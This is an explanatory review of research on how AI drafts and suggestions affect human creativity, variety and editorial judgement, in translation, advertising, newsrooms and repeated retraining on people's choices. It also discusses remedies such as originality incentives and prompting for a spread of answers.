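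Post-editing halved the typing but saved no time overall. Translators averaged 220 seconds per paragraph when post-editing and 216 when working from scratch, although the Catalan pair were faster with a draft and the Dutch pair were slower. Translators paused more often when working from scratch. Studies of post-editing usually count fewer pauses as a benefit because they suggest less mental effort, but Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suspect that these translators found their better solutions during the extra pauses. The translators said that finding such solutions was the part of the job they enjoyed.

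In other experiments, machine translation did save time. *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (Toral, Oliver and Ribas Ballestín, 2020) describes one by Moorkens and colleagues in which six professional translators worked faster with a machine draft of a novel but still preferred translating from scratch because they felt less constrained. Translators' opinions in *QE4PE* (2025) were also mixed. Many valued machine translation for repetitive work and productivity, but some complained about its creativity or its handling of cultural references.

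One of the literary translators admitted that the machine had proposed a nice solution she might not have thought of. Another expected readers to find the two versions of the story identical, but the reviewers found them different and were surprised to learn that the same people had produced both.

### Have better systems closed the gap?

All these translators worked with older systems built only for translation. Language models produce more fluent drafts. One study, *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025), found that professional literary translators saved substantial time by post-editing a language model's output, and that their texts were about as creative as translations from scratch.

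They also found very little difference in creativity between the post-edited texts and the model's raw output. This could mean that the drafts were already good, or that the translators left most of them alone. *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026) reports that when translators received a literary passage from ChatGPT, some kept it almost unchanged and others made small substitutions, such as "a spacious courtyard" for "a spacious square". A better draft gives translators fewer reasons to reconsider it, so they can end up contributing less even as quality rises.

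The broadest evidence on literalness comes from Marmonier and colleagues, who compared human translations into 54 languages with the output of two older translation systems and six openly available language models. Their index combines six measures, including how many words line up one to one with the source, and runs from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal). Human translations scored 0.582. The better of the older systems, run in the usual way, scored 0.615, and the least literal language model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, scored 0.594. The language model's gap from human translations was more than 60% smaller than the older system's, but still statistically significant.

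The older systems translated literally partly because they normally search for the most probable translation. When Marmonier and colleagues instead drew words at random according to the system's own probabilities, literalness dropped to the human level, so the system had already learned freer wordings. But the error score also nearly doubled, from 6.9 to 13.3 on a scale where 25 is the worst.

Asking for another version has a similar effect. When a model produced several translations in a row, each meant to improve on the last, its later attempts became less and less literal. Gemma's translations ended up at about 0.53, much freer than the human ones. Its errors did not fall. The larger Gemma model's average error score rose from 3.5 on the first attempt to 4.1 on the fifth, although it produced a fifth attempt for only some of the texts. An editor who keeps asking for alternatives may get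 more unusual wording without getting a better translation.

The same study also reversed the usual roles by having language models revise human translations. Human revisers changed about half of the drafts, while the models rewrote between 87% and 99% of them. People were slightly more likely to change a literal draft, and the models were slightly more likely to change a free one. These tendencies are very weak (the strongest correlation, about −0.1, explains around 1% of the variation), so they are little help in predicting whether a particular sentence will be changed. The amount of rewriting matters more, because AI revision removed some of the variety that people had put into their drafts in the story-writing chains described earlier. A publisher who uses a model to polish finished human translations risks the same loss.

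Readers can still tell the difference in quality between human and AI translations, but only when they look closely. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) chose 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese that had just appeared in English. They had a pair of AI systems translate the openings, criticise the drafts and revise them, with no human editing. Fifteen keen readers each read about 30 pages of two novels in both the published translation and the AI version.

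After reading the whole excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could be due to chance. When they compared the versions side by side a day later, in passages of about 300 words, they preferred the human one in 522 of 772 cases, or 68%. That difference was statistically significant even after allowing for the judgements coming from only 15 people. Readers also rated the human translations as smoother and more publishable.

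Readers could not reliably tell the AI translations from the human ones. They guessed correctly 17 times out of 30, and tended to prefer the version they believed was human. Some relied on folklore, such as the idea that AI never swears. Automatic quality measures, including language models used as judges, were worse than the readers at identifying what readers liked, and all of them favoured the AI translations.

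The quality of the AI's translation varied much more within a single book than the human translator's did. A good first chapter is therefore weaker evidence that later chapters are good when the translator is an AI, which makes spot checks less reliable for AI translations than for human ones.

Better systems have therefore narrowed the gap in literalness and probably in creativity. It is much less clear whether they have reduced the draft's influence on the post-editor, because Ferstler and colleagues tested unedited AI text and the human revisers in the 54-language study were correcting other people's drafts. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) notes that the stylistic effects of post-editing language model output are still poorly understood. The missing experiment would give twenty translators the same AI draft, have another twenty translate from scratch, and compare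 how much the translations within each group resemble one another.

### Advertising and office work

Clients send translators a draft to correct, but advertising copywriters can use a model in other ways. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements without AI, with a language model as a "ghostwriter" that produced the text, or with the model as a "sounding board" that commented on the person's own draft. They then ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks from users who did not know they were judging the ads.

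Non-experts wrote more successful advertisements when the model acted as a sounding board, but they gained no significant benefit when it acted as a ghostwriter. Experts did worse with the ghostwriter than without AI and, like the literary translators, lost something they could have supplied themselves. Chen and Chan's analysis of the texts suggests that this was due to anchoring, since people who began with the model's copy stayed close to it and produced weaker advertisements.

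When AI is used as a sounding board, it comments on a person's draft, whereas in the story chains people commented on AI drafts and the AI mostly made small changes. The person has already decided what to say and can ignore any comment, but this may not protect variety. The non-experts' advertisements improved because they moved closer in meaning to the experts', but if a hundred beginners all move towards expert practice, their advertisements will also become more alike. Click counts don't measure this loss of variety. They also reflect attention more than accuracy or lasting interest in the product, and they depend partly on whom a platform chooses to show each advertisement.

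*How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from an office experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 250 employees of a technology consultancy in China to work with or without ChatGPT. Supervisors and outside evaluators rated the work of the employees with ChatGPT as more creative. The gain went mainly to people with strong metacognitive habits, who plan how to approach a task, notice when they are making no progress and change course.

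Random assignment makes this good evidence that access to a model can help professionals do more creative work. The evidence that reflection explains who gained is weaker, because the researchers could not assign people to be reflective, and reflective employees may also differ from their colleagues in experience or motivation. Among Doshi and Hauser's short-story writers, by contrast, the least creative people gained most. Those writers could only ask for a ready-made idea, whereas an employee with an open-ended chatbot has to decide what to ask, whether the answer is any good and what to do next, which gives reflective people many more chances to benefit from reflection. The ratings measured each employee's creativity, so they don't show whether the consultancy's ideas as a whole became more alike.

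### Approving copy in the newsroom

News organisations have mostly adopted AI for short, constrained texts. In June 2025, the BBC announced a trial of "At a glance" summaries. A journalist uses a single approved prompt to produce bullet points for an article, then checks and edits them before publication. In a second trial, a model rewrote local reporters' stories in the BBC's house style for a senior journalist to review. The *Wall Street Journal* publishes AI-generated key points with a note that an editor has checked them.

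A single approved prompt makes the output more predictable and easier to check, but it could also spread a preference for one angle through an entire site. Choosing which facts to include is the main editorial decision in a three-line summary, and the model makes the first selection. A journalist who checks each bullet point against the article will catch a false statement more easily than a missing fact.

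Published figures on how often review fails are rare. The *New York Times* reported in March 2025 that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI-generated summaries since the start of that year. Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. Both statements can be true, since 36 corrections would be 1% of 3,600 summaries. But corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed, and an accurate summary can still give a poor idea of the story.

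In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist, including a novel called *Tidewater Dreams* credited to Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and had not verified it. The list was part of a supplement that the paper bought from a syndicate, King Features. The paper relied on the syndicate, and the syndicate relied on the writer. This was not automation bias, at least on the newspaper's side, because its editors had not reviewed the list at all.

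In November 2025, the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* printed a business story that ended with a chatbot's offer to write a "snappier" version for the front page. *Dawn* apologised and said that using AI to edit the story had broken its own rules. Reading to the last paragraph was enough to find this mistake, whereas finding the invented novels took research. Neither case shows how often such mistakes happen, and newspapers also make memorable errors without AI.

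### Review as a legal exemption

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. As adopted, the Act applies the disclosure duty from 2 August 2026. The exemption covers only text, and separate rules apply to AI-generated pictures, sound and video that could pass for real.

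The article doesn't define how thorough the review must be. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to check facts against a source, change anything or have the power to reject the text. Suppose the library editor glances at "Council saves Elm Street library" and approves it. Her newspaper could claim that a person had reviewed the headline, and readers would see no label. The newspaper would have the same exemption if she spent ten minutes with the council's minutes and corrected "saves" to "delays".

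The exemption is reasonable in that a publisher with editorial responsibility is answerable for errors whoever wrote the words, and a label on every story a model had touched would soon mean very little to readers. But it treats review as a substitute for disclosure, and the translation research suggests that the two serve different purposes. In Guerberof-Arenas and Toral's study, post-editors reviewed every sentence, rewrote about half the text and removed most of the errors. The machine's draft still influenced the result, and the post-editors knew this at the time.

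## Do the effects last after the AI is withdrawn, and do they accumulate?

A translator who finds a machine draft constraining and starts her next job from the source text may still remember the machine's phrasing, or may have become less practised at finding her own. The draft can also influence people who read her work and models that developers later train on it.

### After direct answers and after coaching

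In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues gave people a few minutes of AI help and then took it away. In one experiment, 460 people had two minutes per object to list creative uses for everyday objects. For the first three objects, some saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, others saw seven strategies for finding uses themselves, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before listing uses for a new object without AI.

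On the new object, people who had seen ready-made ideas did about as well as people who had never had help. People who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original than those of the group without help (p = 0.009), and the ideas on each person's list were more alike (p = 0.017). The paper also reports greater similarity between different people's ideas, but gives no test result.

The other experiment used word puzzles in which the solver has to find one word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some of the 640 participants received GPT-4o's answers to three puzzles, and others received words associated with each clue. On two further puzzles without AI, people who had received associated words scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had never had help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The scores of people who had received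 answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had never had help.

Kumar and colleagues treat the puzzle as a test of refining and selecting ideas. But the puzzle has one right answer, which people have to find for themselves, so the results don't show whether AI makes an editor worse at choosing among several acceptable headlines.

The paper's general warning that AI help may hinder later independent work fits coaching better than direct answers. Even after coaching, a real loss of skill is unlikely, because each experiment took only 10 to 12 minutes. The coached groups had more to read and may just have been tired. Ready-made ideas may have had little lasting effect because people hardly relied on them. Those who saw seven suggestions submitted only about five ideas per object, and these were less original on average than the suggestions.

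### Ideas that were still alike a month later

The main evidence for a lasting effect on variety comes from a longer experiment, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), in which 61 students did creative tasks on seven consecutive days. Each day, they listed uses for an object and proposed a solution to a product problem, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Thirty-one of them used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Everyone worked without it on days 1 and 7, and in a survey a month later that asked for uses for a sponge. The table shows how diverse their listed uses were.

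| When | Students who never used ChatGPT | Students who used it on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (no AI) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Days 2–6 (average) | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Day 7 (no AI) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| A month later (no AI) | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The students' ideas were much more creative while they had ChatGPT, but most of that advantage disappeared on day 7. Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT limits people's creative capability in the long run. However, after losing access, these students did not score significantly lower than the others on any measure of creativity. One of the paper's tables shows them scoring higher on novelty a month later (p = 0.038), although the text reports no difference.

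The gap in diversity that remained after the AI was withdrawn is less certain than the gap during use. It was larger after a month (0.06) than on day 7 (0.03), though it would be expected to fade. This may be because the task used a different object each time. Another measure, based on a two-dimensional map of the ideas, showed no narrowing on day 7. The paper reports a very low p-value for the gap after a month, but only 61 people supplied the ideas, so the test would overstate the certainty if it treated every pair of ideas as independent. Some students may also have used ChatGPT to answer the survey.

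Kumar and colleagues did not find lasting similarity after people saw ready-made ideas. This partly fails to replicate the result, but their participants saw fixed lists for six minutes, whereas the students worked with a chatbot for five days.

### Lost skill or remembered examples?

In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) hypothesize that sustained AI help gradually weakens people's ability to produce ideas, and they suggest ways to test this.

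Someone who has lost this ability should produce fewer or worse ideas, whereas someone who only remembers the AI's examples may produce ideas as good as before but more like other users' ideas. For instance, after a month of AI-generated headlines about who won and who lost, the library editor might write a good headline unaided but still think of the winner first. Liu and colleagues' results look more like an effect of memory, because the students' creativity was intact but their ideas remained more alike.

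An experiment could distinguish remembering examples from losing skill by giving half the participants ideas from one list and half from another. If people later repeat remembered examples, the ideas of those who saw the same list should be more alike than the ideas of those who saw different lists. If they have lost skill and fall back on obvious ideas, which list they saw should make little difference. Repeating the test over several months would show whether the effect fades.

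People can also do better after the AI is withdrawn because they remember what it told them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some of the gains from an AI assistant remained after the researchers removed it, with no sign of harm. The follow-up came straight after the main task and did not require people to apply the same skills to a new task. They could have been using what the assistant had just told them, so the paper does not call the remaining gains "learning".

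### Stories passed through a network

AI can influence people who never use it, through the work they read. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, tested this by passing stories through networks arranged as five-by-five grids. In each of 25 rounds, a new person or a new call to GPT-4o filled each position, selected a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. All the networks started with the same story, in which John cannot find his key and then hears his cat playing with it behind the front door.

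| Contributors | Mean creativity (1–5) | Change in creativity over the rounds | Mean diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.88 |
| Both | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.86 |

Diversity in the GPT-4o network fell by 0.034 between the first five rounds and the last five. In the mixed network it rose by 0.098, and the mixed network ended with the most varied stories. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys. GPT-4o dropped them early, but its stories then converged on dreams and outer space. Diversity may have risen in the mixed network because GPT-4o moved stories away from the original while people kept them from all moving in the same direction.

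The low diversity of the human network seems to contradict Li and colleagues' story chains, in which people's stories varied far more than the AI's and moved through more themes as people revised them. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Shiiku and colleagues asked everyone to elaborate on the same finished story, so people who did this faithfully wrote similar ones. And because the diversity measure compares the words in the stories, every writer who kept "John" and "cat" lowered the score.

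Shiiku and colleagues seem to have run only one network of each kind, because each condition had 625 contributions in total, the number that one network of 25 positions produces over 25 rounds. A single popular early story could therefore have changed the result. The mixed network was also the least creative on average.

The group's larger experiment, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, is better evidence. It involved 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. The mixed networks again produced the most diverse stories, and this time the stories were also highly creative. People in these networks wrote more varied stories than people in human-only networks, so the extra variety did not come only from adding AI-written stories. Combining GPT and Anthropic's Claude gave part of the benefit without any people. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026),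 Li, Marjieh and colleagues report benefits from mixed groups in a different task, guessing a hidden word.

These results agree with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that AI ideas can add variety when people are imitating one another. They don't show that AI would add variety among people who each start with their own idea.

### Changes in everyday writing and speech

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether AI has a lasting influence or people are still using it. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes research from the University of Southern California in which the variety of writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", also became more common in conversation. The change in speech is better evidence of a lasting influence, since people rarely consult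 a chatbot while talking, but they could have picked up "delve" from one another.

Researchers also disagree about what has become more alike. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Nature Asia press release, describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues used personal statements by 372,793 college applicants to test nearly the opposite prediction, that AI would make the wording more varied and the underlying ideas less so. Many people who wrote after ChatGPT's release may have used it for the texts studied, so comparing their writing with earlier writing cannot show that its influence continues once people stop using it.

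### When people's choices become training data

Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. A dataset called JourneyDB contains pictures that people selected in this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues work out what happens if developers keep training new models on such choices:

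1. The model produces *K* independent candidates.
2. A person picks one, with a probability proportional to e^*r*, where *r* is a reward that represents a taste everyone shares.
3. Developers train the next model on the chosen outputs, and it learns their distribution exactly.
4. The new model produces the next candidates.

Write *w*(*x*) for e^*r*, the weight that the shared taste gives an output *x*. If *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of *x* in round *t*, its probability in the next round is

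$$p_{t+1}(x)=K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+w(x_2)+\dots+w(x_K)}\right]$$

where *x*₂ to *x*_K are the other candidates and 𝔼 is the average over them. This average is always below 1, so the *n*-times limit on a single round of selection still holds. Here, however, each round starts from the distribution that the previous choices produced, and the increases multiply.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write about the rescue, the delay or the budget, and each editor sees two headlines. Let the weight *w* be 4 for the rescue, 2 for the delay and 1 for the budget. Editors then choose the rescue over the delay two times in three and over the budget four times in five, and choose the delay over the budget two times in three. After one round, the rescue's share is

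$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+2\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\left(\tfrac23+\tfrac45\right)=0.437$$

The first term covers pairs with two rescue headlines, and the second covers mixed pairs in which the rescue wins. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Rounds of retraining | Rescue | Delay | Budget | Diversity (Gini–Simpson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 23% | 0.65 |
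| 2 | 55% | 31% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 65% | 27% | 8% | 0.50 |

Diversity barely changes in the first round, so a newspaper that tested only the first retrained model might see no problem.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if this continues without other data, the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward all remain, in their original proportions. With very many candidates, *t* rounds have the same effect as preference training with *β* = 1/*t*. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to *β* = 0.1, the value at which a mild preference turned a 60–40 split into 90–10 in the earlier example.

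The proof depends on everyone having the same taste. In the earlier example with headlines of types A and B, an evenly split group of editors raised type B's share from 10% to 17%. If developers trained the next model on those choices, a second round would raise it to 27%, and later rounds would bring it closer to 50%. Retraining on people's choices can increase variety if their tastes differ enough.

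### How much original data prevents collapse?

Developers can also mix original data into every round. Let *λ* be the ratio of chosen outputs to original data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if *λ* is below 1/(*K* − 1), every later model stays within a fixed distance of the original distribution:

$$D(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{original}})\le-\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr)$$

This condition means that chosen outputs must make up less than 1/*K* of the training data. If people choose from four pictures, more than three-quarters of the data must be original. If they choose from two headlines, more than half must be.

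In the headline example, where editors' choices make up a quarter of the data, the bound is 0.41 nats. The actual change is much smaller, and the shares settle at about 37% rescue, 33% delay and 30% budget.

Developers can exceed the limit without causing collapse. With equal amounts of chosen and original data, the theorem gives no guarantee for pairs of headlines, but the shares in the example still settle at about 44%, 31% and 24%. Any fixed share of original data sets a minimum for each topic it covers. If half the training data is original and a third of that is about the budget, at least a sixth of the next model's headlines will be about the budget. This protection is weaker if AI has already influenced the "original" data.

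People's tastes may also change. Wei and colleagues analyse a version in which people's preferences and the model influence each other, as might happen if editors who see mostly rescue headlines came to expect them. They find that original data again has a stabilising effect, and propose a method for choosing which data to mix in and how much.

### From theorems to deployed systems

The proofs about chosen outputs assume that each new model learns its training distribution perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues also tested the process on real image generators, with a classifier making the choices instead of people. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the classifier's choices determined which 2,500 to keep. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. When the reward favoured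 any image that the classifier was confident about, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose. Wei and colleagues tested their version on images and on news text, using GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

There is evidence for parts of this process in deployed systems, but not for the whole process. JourneyDB shows that people's choices enter datasets that developers can train on. *IDEAFix* (2026) shows that models from different providers propose similar solutions, which lean strongly towards digital technology, even when prompts make individual ideas more novel. But overlapping training data or ordinary preference training could also explain that similarity. To find out how much people's choices contribute, a developer would have to train successive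 versions of the same model with and without those choices and compare the variety of their output.

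## What keeps variety and independent judgement in the process?

A developer can protect variety by mixing original data into each round of training. A newspaper that pays for access to a finished model doesn't control its training, but it can change what it rewards its editors for, what they ask the model for, whether they commit to a view before they see the options, and how suggestions appear on the screen. Researchers have tested all of these measures, but seldom with people choosing from a set of options.

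### Paying for originality

Few people in the experiments described so far could earn more by being different from one another. Jo and Raghavan changed this in two randomised trials, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one, 200 people from Prolific each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera from a list of its features. Half the people in each trial wrote alone. The other half had to use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at least once, but could ask it for anything and edit the results freely.

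The researchers also varied the reward. They asked half the people in each group to imagine a competition in which only the most original entries would earn a bonus. The other half expected a bonus for everyone who met a standard of technical quality, such as good organisation and correct grammar.

The table shows how much more alike the AI users' texts were than the texts of people who wrote alone for the same reward. It uses one of the seven embedding measures that Jo and Raghavan chose in advance.

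| Extra similarity compared with writing alone | Stories, quality bonus | Stories, originality bonus | Pitches, quality bonus | Pitches, originality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's first full draft | 0.196 | 0.221 | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| The text people submitted | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.030 |

People in every group submitted texts that were more varied than the AI's first drafts. Pitch writers offered a bonus for quality kept about two-thirds of the drafts' extra similarity, while those offered a bonus for originality kept about a fifth. The originality bonus made AI users' pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. Stories written for the originality bonus were also more varied on most measures, but not significantly. The story trial had only 50 people per group, half as many as the pitch trial.

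Even with an originality bonus, AI users did not fully match the variety of people who wrote alone. In the pitch trial, the remaining gap was clearest in writing style. Both embedding models designed to capture style showed a significant difference, but only one of the four general-purpose models did. Pitches written with AI can apparently take a fresh angle on the camera and still share a chatbot's style.

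The two groups differed in their instructions as well as their bonuses. In the story trial, people in the originality group read that they should find their voice and stand out. In the pitch trial, people in the quality group read that an unusual approach would not raise their score unless it made the pitch clearer or better. Without a group that received neither message, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the money, the competition or the instructions. If most of it came from the instructions, an editor-in-chief could get most of the benefit without paying bonuses.

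The scoring rules for pitches might also have made the quality group's texts more alike, because they rewarded people for including the camera's main features. But among people who wrote alone, there was no significant difference between the two rewards on the general-purpose measures. If the rules did make the pitches more alike, they probably did so by affecting how much of the AI's text people accepted.

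### Where the extra variety came from

Most AI users asked for at least one complete draft (91% of story writers and 83% of pitch writers). Jo and Raghavan estimated how much of each submission came word for word from the chatbot, excluding phrases the person had typed first. Among pitch writers, the median share was 87% for those offered a bonus for quality and 67% for those offered a bonus for originality.

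Better prompting does not seem to explain the gain. Story writers with an originality bonus spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, but their stories were not correspondingly more varied. Pitch writers put hardly any extra effort into prompting, yet their pitches became much more varied. Most of the gain therefore probably came from what people wrote and changed themselves. This is not certain, because people chose how much AI text to keep, and those who kept little may have been more original writers anyway.

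People who kept more of the AI's text had more experience of writing with AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, their experience averaged 1.84 in the story trial, compared with 1.26 for those who kept less, and 2.14 compared with 1.68 in the pitch trial. Because people who kept more of the AI's text generally produced texts that were more alike, Jo and Raghavan conclude that experienced users tend to produce more similar work. This analysis was exploratory, and experienced users may have had some other goal. Still, the result gives a newspaper no reason to expect its editors to become more original as they get used to the chatbot.

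Texts written for the originality bonus scored somewhat lower on technical quality. A language model scored each text from 2 to 8. In a sample of 40 stories, its scores matched a human reader's exactly in 25 cases and were within one point in 39. When Jo and Raghavan compared only AI-assisted pitches with the same score, those written for the bonus were still more varied at every score from 5 to 8, so poor writing does not explain the difference in variety. The scores did not measure creativity or persuasiveness, so they don't show whether the pitches written for the bonus would have sold more cameras.

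### Do earlier experiments overstate the narrowing?

Jo and Raghavan argue that many earlier experiments overstate how homogenising AI would be in practice. Participants with no reason to stand out may accept the first suggestion to finish quickly, whereas a college applicant has a strong reason to make her essay distinctive. Many experiments also restricted people to one use of the AI, such as requesting a plot or accepting the next few words, which gave them little chance to argue with it or rework its output.

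The change between first drafts and submitted texts supports this objection, since an experimenter who collected only the first drafts would have greatly overestimated how similar the final texts were. But even when people could edit freely, their submitted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons, which covered both trials, both rewards and all seven embedding measures.

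The objection also fits some experiments better than others. Doshi and Hauser's writers had to type every word, so they could not simply accept finished text. In Jo and Raghavan's story trial, everyone planned for up to five minutes before the chatbot became available, so they already had an idea when they first saw AI text. This may have protected some of the variety that people lose when they ask a model for a plot.

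Whether a workplace resembles these trials depends on what it rewards. University admissions may reward originality, but an editor has little reason to be original if she has half a minute per headline and her employer ranks her work by clicks. Earlier experiments may describe her situation fairly well.

She also needs permission to write her own headline, because if she must pick a candidate unchanged, no bonus can help her publish one that the model didn't propose. Jo and Raghavan's participants didn't have this restriction.

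Rewards may help with judgement as well as variety. The same paper cites an experiment by Holstein and colleagues in which different incentives substantially reduced people's overreliance on AI when making decisions.

### Asking the model for a spread of answers

If editors have to choose from a model's proposals, the obvious remedy is to make those proposals more varied. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest changing the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. She can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

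The method builds on the typicality bias described earlier. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward combines an answer's real merit with a bonus for typicality, which they measure by how probable the answer was before preference training:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{old}}(y)$$

Substituting this into the formula for preference training given earlier yields

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{old}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

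If *α* is positive, the exponent is above 1, and common answers become more common even when they are no better than the alternatives. An exponent of 5.4 turns the earlier 60–40 split between rescue and delay headlines into 90–10, even if the two types are equally good. For this to happen, raters only need to favour whatever sounds more familiar, even if they don't otherwise prefer rescues to delays.

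To test the assumption that raters favour probable text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer to which an untuned model assigned a higher probability. The estimated bias, *α*, was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence for the assumption, but equally correct answers can still differ in merit. Clearer answers may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of the estimated bias is a reasonable preference for clarity.

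Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's typical response depends on the request. The most typical response to "name a US state" is a state such as California, while the typical response to a request for a set of states with probabilities is a spread of states. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for such a set, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

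In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. Each diversity score compares 30 outputs in pairs. With the standard version of the method, these outputs came from six requests for five answers each, so 375 of the 435 pairs compare answers from different requests. The gain therefore doesn't come only from differences between answers in the same list, and some of it should carry over to different people who use the same prompt.

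A plain request for several answers is the fairer comparison, since many tools already offer sets. People rated the similarity of pairs of outputs from each method, with these results:

| Average rating (1 = very similar, 4 = very dissimilar) | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

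For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well made more difference for stories and poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less favourable results for probabilities on simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers, coverage was 92.8% with a plain request for a list and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, the two requests did about equally well. These tests didn't include stories or poems, so they don't contradict the earlier results, but they suggest that asking for probabilities doesn't always help.

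The method also restores only some of the variety that training removes. Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. For poems, the base model's diversity was 45%. After preference training, diversity was 11% with separate requests and about 30% with the new prompt.

Its effect on quality is uncertain. People in the study rated only similarity, while another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged quality. Claude's scores for poems were comparable across methods on average, but both the plain list and the standard version of the new prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially with smaller models. More elaborate versions, in which the model reasons first or adds further sets in the same conversation, raised quality with larger models. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, so a newspaper would need to repeat the comparison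 with the model it uses.

Developers can also alter the model itself. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers set during training. In a test in which models list unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and the adjustment reduced this by 10.2 percentage points. The effect was much smaller in longer answers, where repetition within a model fell by 2.4% for sentences and 5.5% for paragraphs. The method requires access to the weights, so a newspaper that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot use it.

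### Does variety on offer survive the choice?

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, nobody chose among the candidates. The closest test was a simulated conversation about giving to charity, in which the model produced several replies at each turn and a program picked one at random, sometimes in proportion to the model's stated probabilities. The simulated donations became more like those of real people. But an editor has preferences, so her choices may preserve much more or much less of the variety than random picks would.

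The library example shows how much those preferences matter. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of headlines about the delay from 10% to 30%, and each editor still sees four independent candidates. The table shows the diversity of the published headlines, again measured as the chance that two of them differ in type.

| Who chooses | 10% of candidates about the delay | 30% of candidates about the delay |
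|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model's first draw) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Editors who always prefer the rescue | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Half prefer the rescue, half the delay | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Editors who always prefer the delay | 0.45 | 0.36 |

If all the editors prefer headlines about the rescue, they discard almost all the variety added by the improved prompt, while a group with mixed preferences keeps most of it. If they all prefer headlines about the delay, the improved prompt makes the published headlines less varied, because more editors can now find the headline they all want. More varied candidates therefore do the most to increase variety in the published headlines when editors have different tastes, or when something rewards them for using less obvious options.

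Personas act at the same point in the process. The earlier persona experiments do not establish whether variety remains after people choose among options, because no participant had to pick one of several texts and leave it unchanged.

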